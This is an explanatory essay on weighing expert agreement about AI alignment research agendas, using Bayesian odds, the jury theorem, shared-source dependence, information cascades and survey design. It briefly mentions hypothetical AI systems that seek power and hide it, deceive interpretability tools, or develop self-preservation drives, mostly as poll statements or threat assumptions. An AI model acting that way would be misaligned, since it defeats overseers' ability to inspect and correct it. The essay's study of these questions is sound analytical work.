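# How much agreement among experts should count in judging AI alignment research agendas

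## When agreement among experts is evidence

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what they should, including systems more capable than the people who supervise them. Researchers have not settled on one method and work on many agendas, which are research programmes that each have their own account of how they would help. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a yearly survey, covers about 70 agendas and gives a "theory of change" for most of them, meaning the steps by which successful research would lead to safer AI. The boundaries between agendas are loose, because an agenda can be defined by similar methods, similar aims, or just a group of people who follow the same leaders, and it may span many papers and organisations.

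Four examples show the range of agendas. Interpretability researchers break a trained neural network down into working components, hoping to predict what the model will do in untested situations. Scalable oversight researchers study how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. In one proposal, debate, AI systems argue against each other, in the hope that a true claim is easier to defend convincingly than a false one. A third group tests models for dangerous capabilities so that companies and regulators know which precautions they already need. And a small number of theorists work on agency and abstraction, looking for mathematical accounts of what a goal or a concept is. They hope eventually to design systems that stay safe even when they reflect on and change themselves.

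A funder who can support only one of these agendas has very little basis for comparing them. Their outputs are a diagram of a network's inner workings, an experiment with debating models, a set of tests and a theorem, and no common scale ranks them. The agendas also rest on different assumptions about how hard alignment is. Arb Research labels many agendas with a "target case", a guess at how hard alignment would have to be for the work to matter. It labels capability evaluation "average" and labels debate and the reverse engineering of networks "worst-case", meaning a world in which AI systems seek power and hide it well. Good results from an agenda designed for one case may count for little in the other.

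Results sometimes settle narrower questions. The survey lists a report in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, and gave the technique a lower priority. But that finding bears on only one tool. Whether interpretability as a whole deserves more money than debate depends largely on how well each would work on systems that do not exist yet, so people ask researchers what they think. Arb's team did the same. They describe themselves as non-specialists in almost everything they cover, spent about two hours on each entry, and asked 50 technical researchers to review the parts they knew best.

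### What one favourable opinion is worth

Suppose everyone has agreed on what it would mean for an agenda to work, and a funder gives it a 20% chance of working. If an expert then says it will work, how much should the funder change that estimate?

Bayes' rule answers this, and it is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The rule is then a single multiplication:

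posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an expert has a 60% chance of favouring an agenda if it will work and a 30% chance if it will not. The expert's support then has a likelihood ratio of 2, so it doubles the odds that the agenda will work from 0.25 to 0.5, which raises the probability from 20% to 33%.

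The strength of an expert's endorsement as evidence depends only on the ratio between the share of agendas that will work that the expert would favour and the share of those that will not. An enthusiast who would favour 90% of the first group and 45% of the second has a ratio of 2, so their endorsement is exactly as strong as evidence as that of any other expert with the same ratio. Someone who likes every agenda has a ratio of 1, so a funder learns nothing from their endorsement.

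Now ten experts favour the agenda, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. Together they multiply the odds by 1,024, from 0.25 to 256, which is a probability of 99.6%. Five experts would have raised it to 89%. The ten experts produce near-certainty even though each is only mildly informative and favours nearly a third of the agendas that will fail.

For the 99.6% to be right, the ratio of 2 has to be right to begin with, and nobody has measured it for judgments about alignment agendas. But suppose it is. The tenth expert must also still be worth a factor of 2 *after the funder has heard the other nine*. Written out in full, the calculation is:

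posterior odds = prior odds × (ratio for expert 1) × (ratio for expert 2, given what expert 1 said) × (ratio for expert 3, given what experts 1 and 2 said) × …

This version always holds. Putting 2 in every bracket is a shortcut that can give a badly wrong answer. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* describes a student who cheats in a logic exam by looking at the answers of three classmates, all about equally good. Anna has one answer and Beth and Chad have the other, but the student saw Chad copy from Beth. Chad's answer would have matched Beth's whether she was right or wrong, so once the student has seen Beth's answer, the ratio for Chad's is 1, and the two-to-one majority is no reason to side with Beth and Chad. Similarly, if nine of the ten experts had copied the first, the funder should have stopped at 33%.

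### Independent, given the truth

The shortcut is justified when experts' opinions are independent given the truth. This means that someone who already knows whether the claim is true could not predict one expert's opinion any better by learning another's. In *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) call this state-conditional independence, the "state" being the fact that makes an opinion right or wrong.

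Experts can judge independently and still have correlated opinions. Competent people often agree because they are looking at the same world and often get it right, so this kind of agreement is not suspicious, and it would be unrealistic to require their opinions to be uncorrelated. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of two jurors. If the first thinks the defendant is guilty, that raises the probability that the defendant *is* guilty, which raises the probability that the second juror will think so too.

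The funder's experts illustrate this. The agenda has a one in five chance of working, and each expert has a 60% chance of favouring it if it will work and a 30% chance if it will not. The probability that a given expert will favour it is therefore 36%. After one expert has favoured it, the probability that the next will do so rises to 40%, so their opinions are correlated. But for someone who already knew that the agenda will work, the probability for the second expert would be 60% whatever the first had said. The opinions are independent given whether the agenda will work, which is the sense that matters. A high rate of agreement therefore does not show by itself that experts are merely echoing one another. The test is whether they agree more than their accuracy alone would explain, and in particular whether they tend to be wrong together.

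Keeping the experts apart does not guarantee independence either. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, imagine two friends, Alex and Jessie, who each expect a thunderstorm tomorrow. They may have worked it out separately, or they may both have heard the same radio forecast. If they heard the same forecast, the second opinion adds very little, even if they never spoke to each other.

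Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, give a test for whether jurors' votes are independent given the truth. An observer who knows for certain that a defendant is guilty learns that the first ten jurors have all voted to acquit. If the votes were independent in this way, the first ten would not help the observer predict the eleventh, since the observer already knows the truth. They do help, because ten wrong votes in a row suggest that something in the courtroom evidence was badly misleading, and the eleventh juror saw the same evidence.

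Suppose the ten alignment experts all formed their view from one widely read demonstration, which had a 62.5% chance of being encouraging if the agenda will work and a 25% chance if it will not. Each expert studies it alone, and has a 90% chance of favouring the agenda if the demonstration was encouraging and a 10% chance if it was not. Each expert therefore has a 60% chance of favouring the agenda if it will work and a 30% chance if it will not. That is a likelihood ratio of 2, so each expert's view alone is exactly as informative as before. If all ten favour the agenda, the demonstration was almost certainly encouraging, but their agreement provides no further evidence about whether the agenda will work. An encouraging demonstration has a likelihood ratio of 62.5 to 25, or 2.5, so the funder should end at 38%.

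The same ten endorsements, from people with the same individual reliability, can therefore justify confidence of 99.6% or 38%. In the second case nobody copied, conferred or gave way to pressure, but everyone relied on the same demonstration. Endorsements from a thousand more of its readers would leave the figure at 38%.

### The jury theorem

The classical argument for trusting numbers is older than any of this. In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet proved what is now known as the jury theorem. A group votes between two answers, one of which is correct. In the usual modern statement the theorem has two conditions:

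- **Competence:** whichever answer is correct, each judge has the same probability *p* of voting for it, and *p* is above one half.
- **Independence:** the votes are independent given the truth.

Under these conditions the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. For *n* judges it is the chance of more than *n*/2 successes in *n* independent tries:

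P(majority right) = sum over all *k* greater than *n*/2 of C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* judges out of *n*. If judges are right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. Weaker judges need far larger crowds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Long descriptions for some figures in Jury Theorems*, a group whose members are right 60% of the time passes 80% accuracy at 17 members, while a group whose members are right 51% of the time needs 1,771.

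When judges share a source, the independence condition fails. Each judge can be just as competent as before over many questions, so the failure is hard to detect by checking people's credentials one at a time. The table compares judges who are independent given the truth with judges who all rely on one body of evidence. In the shared case, the evidence points the right way 62.5% of the time and each judge reads it correctly 90% of the time, so each judge is right 60% of the time, as in the independent case.

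| Number of judges | Majority right, judges independent given the truth | Majority right, judges sharing one body of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 61.8% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 62.5% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 62.5% |

Dietrich and List prove the general result behind the right-hand column. As the jury grows, its accuracy approaches but never exceeds the probability that the evidence is not misleading, because voting cancels individual mistakes in reading the evidence but not faults in the evidence itself. They conclude that if the standard of proof is high enough, even a unanimous jury may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt, however large it is.

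If we hold fixed the truth, the shared evidence and everything else the judges have in common, their remaining errors may well be independent, but the theorem's competence condition then fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that some bodies of evidence are misleading, and in those cases judges are wrong more often than right. A more modest theorem survives, which requires only that judges be competent more often than incompetent across the different circumstances they might face. Larger groups still do better under this theorem, but their accuracy levels off at a ceiling set by how often the circumstances make judges more likely to be right than wrong.

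The theorem assumes that all judges are equally competent. Adding judges who are much less competent than the existing ones can make the majority less reliable. Widening a poll about an alignment agenda from the few people who have worked on it to the many who have heard of it could have this effect.

Opinions that depend on one another can still count as evidence. Pilditch and colleagues review a result by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann about measuring instruments of doubtful reliability. Two positive readings from the same instrument can sometimes support a hypothesis more than one positive reading from each of two instruments, because the repeat is a sign that the instrument is not just producing noise. When people share a source, that is a reason to calculate how much their agreement should count, which depends on what they share and how good it is.

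Anyone who relies on expert opinion about alignment agendas therefore has two jobs. The first is to weigh agreement that already exists. Since nobody can make those opinions independent after the fact, this means establishing what the experts agreed on, finding out what they had in common when they formed their views, and discounting their agreement accordingly. The second is to collect opinions that are stronger evidence, by choosing whom to ask and getting their answers before they have heard each other's.

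## What exactly the researchers agreed on

A funder who hears that most alignment researchers support interpretability first needs to know what "support" means. The researchers might believe that interpretability is important, that it is tractable, that it should get the next dollar of funding, or that it would be enough by itself. Evidence for one of these claims may not be evidence for another.

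An agenda is important if its success would greatly reduce the harm AI could do. It is tractable if more money or effort would bring real progress. It deserves the next dollar if an extra dollar would do more good there than anywhere else, which depends partly on how much money it and the alternatives already have. It would be enough by itself if its success would make AI safe without any other agenda.

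One researcher can easily say yes to some of these and no to others. An interpretability researcher might think that a reliable way to read a model's goals would prevent most disasters, and that the field is making steady progress towards such a method. They might also think that interpretability already has more money than good projects to spend it on, so they would give the next dollar to debate. And they might doubt that a company in a hurry would act on what the tools revealed. A funder who counts this person as a supporter of interpretability is right about their views on importance and tractability, but wrong about their views on the next dollar and sufficiency.

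Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is a real agenda with a mixed record of this kind. It aims to train each generation of AI with help from weaker AIs, which break hard tasks into parts that people can check. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), which compares safety techniques by the ways they could fail, places IDA among those with the fewest ways to fail. But it concludes that companies are unlikely to pay for IDA because the extra cost could put them behind competitors. A researcher who accepted both points could call IDA important and still expect it to achieve little.

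Rankings also change with the question. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 experts to rank ways of protecting AI systems from theft, sabotage and misuse, once by importance and once by cost-effectiveness. The two top-five lists have no items in common. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first for importance, and an open collection of security tools and guidance came first for cost-effectiveness.

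### A survey of 105 research areas

The most detailed ranking of technical safety research comes from O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, who asked about importance and tractability separately. They divided the field into 105 areas in 20 categories and invited 515 researchers, of whom 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise and rated the areas within them, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), on two statements:

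- **Importance:** solving the area's core problems and putting the solutions into use would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion of damage.
- **Tractability:** about $10 million of extra, targeted funding over two years would lead to significant, measurable advances.

O'Brien and colleagues then multiplied each area's average importance by its average tractability to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. The table shows some of their results.

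| Rank | Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 3 | Evaluating deception and scheming (also persuasion and models' awareness of their situation) | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 6 | Detecting hidden or unmeasured capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 |
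| 32 | Debate | 4.10 (10) | 3.50 (10) | 14.35 |
| 44 | Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
| 47 | IDA | 4.00 (9) | 3.22 (9) | 12.89 |
| 59 | Embedded agency (theory of agents that are part of their environment) | 3.55 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 10.96 |
| 60 | Feature and circuit analysis (taking networks apart) | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 |
| 71 | Causal incentives (mathematical analysis of what a system has reason to do) | 2.90 (10) | 2.90 (10) | 8.41 |

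Six of the top ten areas concern tests for dangerous capabilities, and theoretical work mostly ranks low. The importance statement is about what would follow if the research succeeded, and the tractability statement requires only measurable progress within two years, so an expert can agree with both without expecting the agenda to work. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the two-year limit counts against slow research. For example, someone who thinks embedded agency needs fifteen years of work should rate its tractability low even if they would happily fund it.

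Because the promise score multiplies the average ratings for importance and tractability, it can also be a score that no rater would have given when raters are split. Suppose one rater gives an area 5 for importance and 1 for tractability, and another gives it 1 and 5. Each of them would score its promise at 5 out of 25, but both averages are 3, so the area gets a 9.

O'Brien and colleagues also report that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable, and they call this a strong signal for funders. This is good evidence that experts think there is something worth funding, but it can't help funders choose between agendas, because the result would be the same if every respondent had picked a different area.

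### What four ratings can settle

Four of the five top-ranked areas owe their importance scores to only three or four people. A standard error shows how much this matters. It is a rough measure of how much an average would vary if someone repeated the survey with a new random group of the same size:

standard error = *s* / √*n*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the answers (their typical distance from the average) and *n* is the number of raters.

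Take the third-ranked area, evaluating deception and scheming. Its importance score of 4.75 from four people can only have come from three 5s and one 4, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5 and a standard error of 0.25. Its tractability score of 4.25 could have come from several sets of answers. The closest agreement possible is one 5 and three 4s, which again gives a standard error of 0.25. If we treat the two averages as independent, the standard error of their product is about

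√(4.25² × 0.25² + 4.75² × 0.25²) ≈ 1.6

The third-ranked area scored 20.2, and two standard errors either side give a range from 17.0 to 23.4. The area ranked first scored 21.25 and the one ranked fifteenth scored 17.0, so the third-ranked area could easily have come first or fifteenth. This range assumes the most favourable case. If the four tractability answers were three 5s and a 2, which also average 4.25, the standard error of the score would be 3.7. If one person had chosen one step lower on each question, the area would have dropped from third place to a tie for ninth.

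The formula gives a misleading result for the top-ranked area. All three people who rated its importance strongly agreed, so the calculated standard error is zero, even though three answers are too few to settle the matter.

Having more raters makes an area's score more precise, but not enough to settle the order near the top. Sixteen people rated the detection of hidden capabilities, and they agreed more closely than the raters of almost any other area. The standard error of its score is about 0.8, so a range of two standard errors either side runs from roughly second place to fifteenth. The survey does separate the top from the bottom. Causal incentives, with ten raters and a standard error of about 1.8, scores about ten points lower, a gap far too large to attribute to sampling error. These calculations treat the respondents as a random sample of experts, which they were not, and don't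 account for what the 462 people who did not reply would have said.

Averages can also hide a dispute. O'Brien and colleagues found the most disagreement, measured by the variance of the answers, over AI architectures designed to be provably safe (2.63 for importance and 2.97 for tractability). Feature and circuit analysis came second. Its average importance of 3.43 suggests mild approval, but the variance was 2.95. Only two sets of seven answers fit both figures, and neither includes a "neutral". In one, four people agreed that it was important and three disagreed. In the other, five agreed and two strongly disagreed.

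By contrast, validating and applying interpretability methods was among the five areas with the least disagreement. So it is roughly right to say that researchers support interpretability if that means checking and using the tools, but they are split on taking networks apart to find their components.

### Worry about AI is not support for an agenda

Many surveys that people cite in arguments about alignment don't cover research agendas. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics and about a tenth safety researchers. In the headline result, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77% in the detailed results).

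But 43% also agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. The two figures add up to about 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements. The statements are compatible, since a researcher can take a risk seriously and still think that others exaggerate it. But the 78% therefore includes many people who would probably disagree about how much to spend on alignment, and Field did not ask them which research they would fund.

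Field found that the experts' beliefs fell into two clusters. In the first, AI is a controllable tool, future systems will have no goals of their own, people can always switch them off, and the risks are overstated. In the second, AI is an agent that may escape control, advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation, and researchers should worry about catastrophe. The beliefs in each cluster tend to go together, but individuals can hold beliefs from both, as the overlap above shows.

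Experts who knew less about the safety literature tended to be less worried, and Field suggests that unfamiliarity explains some of their scepticism. But the link is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether people called the risks overstated. (Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on.) The causation may also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

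*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a newer and larger study, has the same problem. It collected the judgments of 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk, but agreement that a risk is serious does not show that any current agenda would reduce it. Agreement on a list of research topics does not show this either. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers a wide range of work, from evaluating systems to verifying that they meet their specifications. People can endorse such a list because they think each topic belongs on it, yet disagree completely about which should get the most money.

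### What alignment researchers think of the agendas

In 2024, AE Studio, a technology company with its own alignment agenda, surveyed alignment researchers about research agendas. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, report answers from about 125 people, nearly all of whom they recruited through a post on the forum LessWrong. Respondents were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, followed by practical ways of controlling current kinds of model, then plans to have AI solve alignment, and finally theory.

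The same researchers called evaluations and interpretability promising, but they generally did not think that alignment research was on track to solve the problem or that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well. Berg and colleagues, who favour neglected approaches themselves, conclude that funders should look for them. The survey does not show that any particular neglected approach would do better.

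Berg and colleagues also asked respondents to predict how the community would answer. Respondents predicted very accurately which agendas their colleagues would find promising, so a funder in 2024 could have learned how popular an agenda was from almost any alignment researcher. Their predictions on other subjects were poor. Most respondents did not expect AI with general human-level abilities within five years, but they thought that most of their colleagues did. They also wrongly predicted that colleagues would see alignment research as incompatible with work on making AI more capable.

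"Promising" is a weak basis for a ranking because a respondent can call every option promising. This problem came up in the comments on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, which also covers a survey of effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. They had rated AI risk as less promising than global health or animal welfare. A commenter objected that in larger surveys, which asked how many resources each cause should get, the most involved members had put AI risk near the top. The surveys had different samples as well as different wording, so the exchange did not establish why the results differed. But the AE Studio side accepted that the question about resources was the better guide to action.

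The most recent attempt to find out what alignment researchers think comes from CaML, a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) opened a first set of polls in June, and *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) opened a second in July. CaML's report on the second set, *What is the alignment community thinking*, compares the private answers of a panel of 14 researchers with 1,444 votes from forum users across 15 statements.

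One statement was that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. Of the forum voters, 84% agreed. The panel's average was only +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5, with a standard deviation of 2.6. For 14 people that is a standard error of 0.7, so the panel showed no clear leaning. The forum vote counts against the belief that interpretability would be enough by itself, but not against interpretability research. Someone who thinks a deceptive AI could fool the tools may want more money spent on making them harder to fool.

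### False agreement and false disagreement

People who read the same words differently can appear to agree or disagree when they don't. CaML's voters were most divided over whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering, but both groups could have accepted the same facts. The comments suggest that many of those who agreed were comparing the community's attention to this suffering with how much suffering is at stake, while those who disagreed were comparing it with the attention most people give it.

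Even "alignment" has no fixed meaning. In *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment*, Nguyen and peterbarnett (2026) class capability evaluations as indirect safety work, outside alignment proper, yet evaluations were among the favourite "alignment" directions in the AE Studio survey. A survey's label can also change after people have answered. O'Brien and colleagues presented their survey to respondents as one about "AI Assurance and Reliability", but their report was about "AI Reliability & Security". *Expert Survey*, their abstract of the same study for the machine learning conference ICML, has "AI Safety & Security" in its title. A reader who knows only that title could easily think the survey had used the same words.

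Technical terms can create false disagreement. Field's abstract reports that 21% of experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but the detailed results show that 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. Yet 51% agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, so some experts accepted a version of the idea without being familiar with the term. A poll that used only the technical term would have missed them.

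The number of people who answered each question matters more than the size of the whole survey. O'Brien and colleagues' 53 experts gave 546 assessments, or about five per area. Field's averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven people answered. Interviews need particular care because people who do not mention a view do not necessarily reject it, as the interviewer warns in *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews from 2023 and early 2024.

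Both studies also lacked some relevant respondents. O'Brien and colleagues left 29 of their 105 areas out of the ranking because too few people had rated them, including every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. The absence of these areas does not mean that experts found them unpromising. *Big Picture AI Safety* interviewed nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential early safety organisation, although many interviewees criticised it.

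CaML's panel had the opposite problem, with too many people from one part of the field. On average, it leaned towards the view that extra work on risks of vast suffering matters more than extra work on risks of human extinction and similar catastrophes (+1.2), while forum voters leaned the other way (−1.2). A reader pointed out that about half of the 14 members worked mainly on animals, digital minds or extreme suffering, and CaML agreed that the panel was skewed.

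Finally, words such as "more", "overrated" and "underfunded" need a comparison. Two researchers who both want more money for debate may still disagree about how a funder should divide its budget, if one means more than debate gets now and the other means more than interpretability gets. A clearer statement would require researchers to choose between two agendas even if they think both deserve more money: "An extra $10 million over the next two years would reduce the risk of severe harm more if it went to debate than if it went to capability evaluations."

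## Where the opinions came from

Once a funder has a precise claim and a list of experts who accept it, the next step is to find out how each came to accept it. Ten researchers may all say that debate should get the next $10 million because each of them studied it separately, because they all read the same paper, or because nine of them trust the tenth. Their survey answers would look the same in all three cases.

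Pilditch and colleagues distinguish three ways sources can be linked, using the example of a patient who gets the same diagnosis from two doctors.

- **Shared evidence:** both doctors relied on the same test results.
- **Direct conferring:** one doctor told the other her conclusion.
- **Shared background:** the doctors had similar training, so they tend to make the same mistakes even when they look at different evidence.

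A funder's remedy depends on why the researchers agree. If ten researchers all relied on one demonstration, a new experiment that uses a different method could give them separate evidence. If they all learned to judge research from the same teachers, they might misread the new experiment in the same way, and the funder would do better to ask someone who trained elsewhere. If they discussed the agenda with each other, the funder needs to know what each of them thought beforehand.

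Conferring can also make an opinion more valuable. If a funder can reach only one of two researchers, it helps if that researcher has already listened carefully to the other, because her opinion then reflects what both of them know. This becomes a problem if the funder later hears from the other researcher too and counts the same evidence twice.

### What a shared source costs

Pilditch and colleagues put numbers on the case of Alex and Jessie, the two friends who expect a thunderstorm. You start out thinking that a storm is 50% likely. Weather forecasts are right 80% of the time, and the published figures imply that each friend also passes a forecast on correctly 80% of the time. If there will be a storm, the probability that Alex predicts one is therefore

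0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

and if there won't be, it is 0.32. Alex's prediction has a likelihood ratio of about 2.1 and raises your belief to 68%.

Jessie then predicts a storm too. If she heard a different forecast, her prediction also has a ratio of 2.1 and raises your belief to 82%. If she heard the same forecast as Alex, your belief rises only to 76%, because her prediction mainly confirms that the forecast was for a storm, raising the probability of that from 80% to 94%. The forecast is still wrong one time in five, so your belief can never pass 80%, however many listeners repeat it.

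### When opinions arrive through other people

This calculation works because you hear from Alex and Jessie directly. Pilditch and colleagues then add a third friend, Danny, who has talked to both of them, and you hear only from him. Whether Alex and Jessie heard the same forecast should still matter, but to calculate the effect, you now have to specify how Danny responds to what they tell him. In the example, he has a 70% chance of predicting a storm if both friends did, 50% if they disagreed and 30% if neither did. If he predicts a storm, your belief that one is coming rises from 50% to 57%, whether his friends heard one forecast or two.

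The two results tie exactly because, with these numbers, each friend who predicts a storm adds the same 20 points to Danny's chance of predicting one. If his chance were 70% when both friends predicted a storm and 30% otherwise, the results would differ, but by less than half a percentage point.

The numbers describe how Danny uses his friends' reports, and nobody can derive from them how he *should* use them. If he knew that two friends had heard the same forecast, a sensible Danny would give their reports less weight. But you would have to know how much less, which is what you wanted to calculate. Even if you could work it out, you would have described an ideal Danny instead of the one who spoke to you. Pilditch and colleagues conclude that people generally cannot know accurately how strong testimony is. In practice, people usually don't know who has talked to whom either.

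Their partial remedy is for people to pass on details of the source along with the claim. If Sue, Janice and Steve each tell you that John saw a bear on Tuesday at 10pm, you can tell that there was one sighting, which you couldn't if each told you only that someone saw a bear.

Forecasts about AI pass from person to person. In October 2022, 91 users of two online forums answered a survey about whose judgment they relied on for AI timelines, meaning how soon very powerful AI will arrive. According to *Deference on AI timelines*, they named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her forecasts, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Cotra later wrote that she now deferred heavily to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. So an engineer at METR and a forum user who relies on Cotra may look like two independent sources, even if much of the user's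 view came from METR through her.

### How a crowd can rest on two experiments

Agreement can mislead even when everyone has private evidence and reasons well. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published models in which people decide one after another and see what earlier people decided, but not the evidence they had. This can produce an information cascade, in which people rationally ignore their own evidence.

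In a simple version, researchers take turns saying whether an agenda will work. Each starts from even odds and has run a private experiment whose result is right 60% of the time, so an encouraging result multiplies the odds of success by 1.5 and a discouraging one divides them by 1.5. If the evidence balances exactly, a researcher goes by their own result.

1. Mei gets an encouraging result and says the agenda will work.
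2. Omar also gets an encouraging result and agrees. A discouraging one would have cancelled out Mei's, and he would have disagreed, so everyone can infer his result from his answer.
3. Lena gets a discouraging result. But she has inferred two encouraging ones, so the odds are 1.5 × 1.5 ÷ 1.5 = 1.5, and she agrees too.
4. Tom knows that Lena would have agreed whatever her result was, so he learns nothing from her answer. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

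A hundred researchers can agree because of just two experiments. With these numbers, the group settles on the wrong answer about 31% of the time. If 101 researchers ran the same experiments and voted without knowing each other's views, the majority would be wrong only about 2% of the time.

A cascade is also easy to break. If Lena published her data, the next researcher with a discouraging result would be back at even odds and would go by their own result.

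Alignment researchers publish arguments and data as well as verdicts, so a pure cascade among them is unlikely. A cascade is more likely among funders, who can often see that another funder made a grant but not why. Lewars (2026) argues in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* that smaller organisations usually follow the dominant grantmakers' assessments. If so, three grants to the same project may reflect only one careful evaluation.

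### Who gets asked

The way organisers choose respondents can also produce agreement. The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for people who lead work on risks that could cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Its organisers surveyed attendees in February, before the 2026 meeting, and published the answers of the 59 who consented.

The clearest result was that 43 of the 59 respondents (73%) wanted more or much more effort to go into preventing AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize lasting power. The average was +0.78 on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). Work on "better futures" averaged +0.51. Work on takeover by misaligned AI, the danger that most alignment research addresses, averaged −0.14. Respondents who expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2032 leaned towards more effort on it, and those who expected AGI later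 leaned towards less. The survey defined AGI as AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, and the median respondent gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2033.

Respondents' median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, the mean was 34%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. But when asked to pick up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% picked technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14. The top tier was advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the US.

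Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected to how the organisers presented these results. He wrote that they had invited people partly because of shared views and had given them a reading list with memos by prominent members of the same group, several of which argued for more work on AI-enabled human takeover. They had then polled the attendees and presented the answers as agreement among "leaders and key thinkers". He guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk.

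An organiser accepted part of this, agreeing that the meeting selected for concern about existential risk, that some talks and popular memos stressed AI-enabled takeover, and that some people had read those memos before they answered. But the organisers highlighted particular memos only at the start, and soon ranked the memos by attendees' votes. Memos about the risks of aligned AI got many votes, while some of the highlighted memos got fewer. The organiser also thought that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, but didn't have full data on this.

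The timing could be checked by comparing the answers of people who had and hadn't yet read the memos. The votes are a weaker defence. They show that attendees liked these memos, but a higher-ranked memo also gets more readers, so people who answer after reading it may still share a source.

Neither point addresses the complaint about who attended. Another commenter said the organiser had misread the complaint, because other camps also care about existential risk. The commenter named five such camps: the people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Pause AI campaign, academic machine learning, researchers who study the social and political side of safety or groups of interacting AIs, and the people around Anthropic. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The commenter said a better test was whether the organisers had invited the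 strongest critics of the prevailing view from each camp, and guessed that the summit would get a medium score.

Kulveit also questioned the survey's wording, which asked whether "on the current margin" the community should direct more or fewer resources to each risk. He suggested that some attendees would have imagined a growing budget and answered "more" for everything, while others would have imagined a fixed budget, in which more for one risk means less for another. Two people with identical priorities could therefore give misaligned AI a +1 and a −1. The organisers had called the slightly negative average for misaligned AI perhaps their most surprising result, but it is too close to zero to be reliable given this ambiguity. The result for AI-enabled takeover is much larger, so the wording matters less there than the choice of attendees.

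When organisers favour supporters in their invitations, each endorsement becomes weaker evidence, as a rough calculation shows. In this example, each expert has a 60% chance of favouring an agenda that will work and a 30% chance of favouring one that will not, and organisers are three times as likely to invite a supporter as a doubter. About 82% of those invited will then favour an agenda that will work, and 56% will favour one that will not, so the likelihood ratio of an endorsement falls from 2 to 1.45. Even if the experts are otherwise independent, ten endorsements would raise a funder's estimate that the agenda will work from 20% to 91%, compared with 99.6% without the selection. A doubt becomes stronger evidence, multiplying the odds by 0.42 instead of 0.57, because doubters were less likely to be invited.

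### A text with a hundred contributors

Song, Xue and colleagues followed a different procedure for *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). They began with the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, and with more than a dozen lists of research priorities, including ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A planning committee of eight, including Bengio, wrote a draft. The committee sent it to all participants in a Singapore conference, more than 100 people from 11 countries, and revised it over several rounds of written and spoken feedback.

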